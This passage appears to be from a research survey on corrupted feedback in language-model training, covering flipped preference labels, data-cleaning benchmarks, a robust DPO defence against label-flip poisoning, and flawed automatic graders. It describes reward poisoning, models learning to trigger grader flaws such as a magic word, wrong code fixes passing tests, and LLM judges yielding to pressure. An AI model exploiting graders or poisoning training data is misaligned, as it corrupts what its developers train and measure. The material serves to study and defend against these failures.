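Asking annotators to confirm their choices may not help much. Wu had 50 people compare answers and then explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed the rejected answer as the selected one, and participants did not report 91% of these swaps. They agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time.

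Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of its labels at random. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score difference between chosen and rejected answers for an 86-million-parameter model, while the same drop in a 2-billion-parameter model required reversing about 33%. Yet with 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

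The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain the contrast. If 80% of people prefer answer A, reversing 10% of choices at random lowers the fitted score difference from 1.39 to 1.05, and reversing 20% lowers it to 0.75. A still scores higher in both cases, so a test that checks only which answer scores higher would show no change.

More sensitive tests detected as little as 10% corruption by comparing several trained models, and 20% by testing a single model. But Wu points out that these tests require either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and standard practice provides neither.

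The reward model's scores can also be misleading. With half the labels reversed, picking the answer with the highest score out of 64 gave no better results than picking at random, although the highest score kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew.

Replacing people with language models does not solve the problem. Wu told 15 language-model judges that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu instead reported their choice correctly but pressed them to reconsider, the median judge changed its choice 91% of the time.

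Removing unreliable annotators can also change which labels are treated as correct. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. An owner cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the filter removed noise, an attack or a minority view.

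### Filtering suspicious comparisons

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table shows the average scores for three of the methods. The committee consisted of six public reward models and flagged a comparison when more than half disagreed with its label. The single judge was GPT-4o.

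| Dataset | No cleaning | Committee, flagged pairs removed | Committee, flagged labels reversed | Single judge, flagged pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 |

In every dataset, removing flagged comparisons worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li read a sample of the flagged comparisons and found that many had vague prompts that led to two poor answers, a problem that reversing the label does not fix.

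These datasets contained ordinary noise but no deliberate attack. Human preferences also have no known correct labels, so Yeh and Li could not measure how many bad labels the filters missed or how many good ones they discarded. The committee's members are public, so an attacker could run the same filter before choosing what to alter. The benchmark did not test this.

A committee's votes may also be less independent than its size suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic graders, cites a finding that nine leading language-model judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

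### Training that limits the damage

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) follow up their own attack study with a defence that scores each comparison by how far reversing its label could shift the gradient, without trying to identify the false labels. The score is the same whether or not someone has already reversed the label, so an attacker who only reverses labels cannot manipulate it. If the owner expects at most K reversals, the defence removes the K comparisons with the highest scores. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

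For any K reversals, the remaining error in the gradient is at most

error caused by the removal + Kδ/(N − K)

where δ is the highest score still in the data. For example, take 1,000 comparisons, of which 100 have a score of 1.5 and the rest at most 0.5. Without the defence, 100 reversals can shift the average gradient by up to 0.15. With it, they can shift it by only about 0.06, but the removal itself can add an error of up to 0.2, even if nobody has attacked.

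The version of this guarantee that uses only the scores is never tighter than the corresponding limit for undefended DPO. Whether the defence helps therefore depends on how much the removed comparisons differ from the rest, and only experiments can show that it does.

Yang and colleagues reversed 48,000 of 160,000 training comparisons, or 30%, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean data. When the reversed comparisons were the ones the defence removes, the defence cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against a targeted attack, combining removal with a penalty on large weight changes gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. When a smaller share of labels was reversed, the error from the defence could outweigh the damage from the attack.

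The guarantee covers attackers who know the defence, but the two attacks in the main experiments did not adapt to it. The guarantee fails if the owner underestimates K. It applies only to log-linear policies, though there were preliminary tests on small neural networks.

Voting certificates developed for stored MDP data should be easier to apply to human feedback than defenses that need a model of how honest annotators disagree. If an owner split the comparisons among separately trained reward models, reversing one comparison could change only one model's vote, however many of that model's predictions it affected.

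### Errors in automatic graders

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human choices with an automatic grader. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives an answer a reward of 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it doesn't. The grader may compare the answer with a reference, run tests on a program or use another language model to judge the answer. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of the mistakes such graders make.

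If the mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right, they shrink the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers by a factor of

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

The table gives three of the survey's examples. The first two graders marked answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the third was tested on different data.

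| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

When J is positive, random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed, so J alone does not predict the outcome.

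Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, the grader accepted any answer containing a certain word, and the share of correct answers ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Such a flaw works like reward poisoning without an outside attacker, because training reinforces whatever the grader accepts.

Programming tests have similar gaps. On a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 18.4% of tasks in one attempt and 28.5% after repeated attempts.

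Hardening a grader against known weaknesses helps, but new ones can still be found. In one study, fine-tuning a language-model judge on inputs known to fool it cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a fresh search found inputs that the hardened judges wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Only seven of the 58 studies tested defences against errors of this kind during training, each on one task or a few models.

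Checking a grader's accuracy before training is not enough, because the answers it grades change as the model improves. One grader that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Rising benchmark scores are also poor evidence that a grader works. Training one Qwen model with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, and researchers still disagree about why.

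Occasional checks by a trusted grader protect less here than in a bandit problem, where the learner can ignore every unchecked reward. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model kept learning from the faulty grader between checks. Using a trusted grader on every tenth training step meant that training was delayed instead of permanently stalled, but preventing a collapse required a trusted grader on every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty grader.
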